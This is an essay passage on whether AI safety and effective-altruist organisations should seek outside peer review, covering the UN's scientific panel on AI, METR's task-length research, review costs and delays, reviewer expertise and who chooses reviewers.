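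In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call for candidates, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they should find it easier to contradict their own governments, but the General Assembly still appoints them. The nationality limit broadens the panel's experience but excludes some specialists, because much of the most advanced AI research takes place in two countries.

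### The 2026 argument for outside review

In May 2026 an effective altruist argued online that the movement's organisations should pay outside experts to review their research. The writer said that review would improve the work, and that better work would persuade experts, officials and the public, most of whom do not share the movement's expectation that human-level AI is close. On his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, David Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, argued at greater length for engaging with peer review.

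The writer cited the example of METR's research on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which the writer thought contained avoidable errors. Outside experts might have caught some of them in the proposal and made METR disclose others in the paper. The writer blamed the lack of outside review on hostility to mainstream institutions and a wish to rely only on the community for ideas and criticism.

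A mathematician agreed that effective altruists should send more research to journals but doubted the commercial service the writer had recommended, which promised reviews within ten days. Journals usually gave this mathematician 60 to 90 days for a single review, and the whole process took at least six months. That delay may not matter for a philosophical argument, but it could make a review of a risk report useless, because the company may have replaced the model before the review arrives. METR drafted its review of the Opus 4.6 report in two weeks.

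Cost was another problem. The writer asked whether $150 to $250 per review would persuade the mathematician to work faster. The mathematician, who had spent 10 to 15 hours on a recent review, called that meagre and thought $300 to $500 plus tax would be reasonable. Another commenter thought even this was too low, citing an AI model's figure of $1,600 to $4,200 for three reviewers. The Alignment Journal's managing editors estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so even the highest of these prices would add less than 10% to the cost of a paper. It is probably harder to find qualified people with time to review than to pay them.

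A more serious objection is that reviewers may not know the subject. One researcher in the later Alignment Forum discussion complained that existing journals and conferences have few reviewers who know alignment, and that their reviews dwell on distractions. This is a good reason not to send a paper on AI deception to a general computer science journal. It is a weaker reason to avoid reviewers from other fields for work such as METR's, much of which depends on sampling and statistics that they understand well.

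Paying experts and using journals also differ in who chooses the reviewers. An organisation that hires its own reviewers is in the same position as authors who suggest theirs. If it wants the review partly to persuade the public, it has a reason to hire people who will approve. A journal's editor has no such reason. An organisation that can't wait for a journal could pay a third party such as The Unjournal to choose the reviewers, and agree beforehand to publish whatever they write.

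Buying reviews from an unfamiliar field also requires some knowledge of that field. The writer had believed that a major academic publisher ran the ten-day service, and a Google chatbot wrongly confirmed this. A commenter pointed out the mistake.

The writer also suggests having experts read the proposal before the research begins, which avoids some of these problems. A review this early can be short, and the researchers can still change their methods easily. Praise for a plan has little publicity value, so an organisation that asks for an early review probably wants the criticism.
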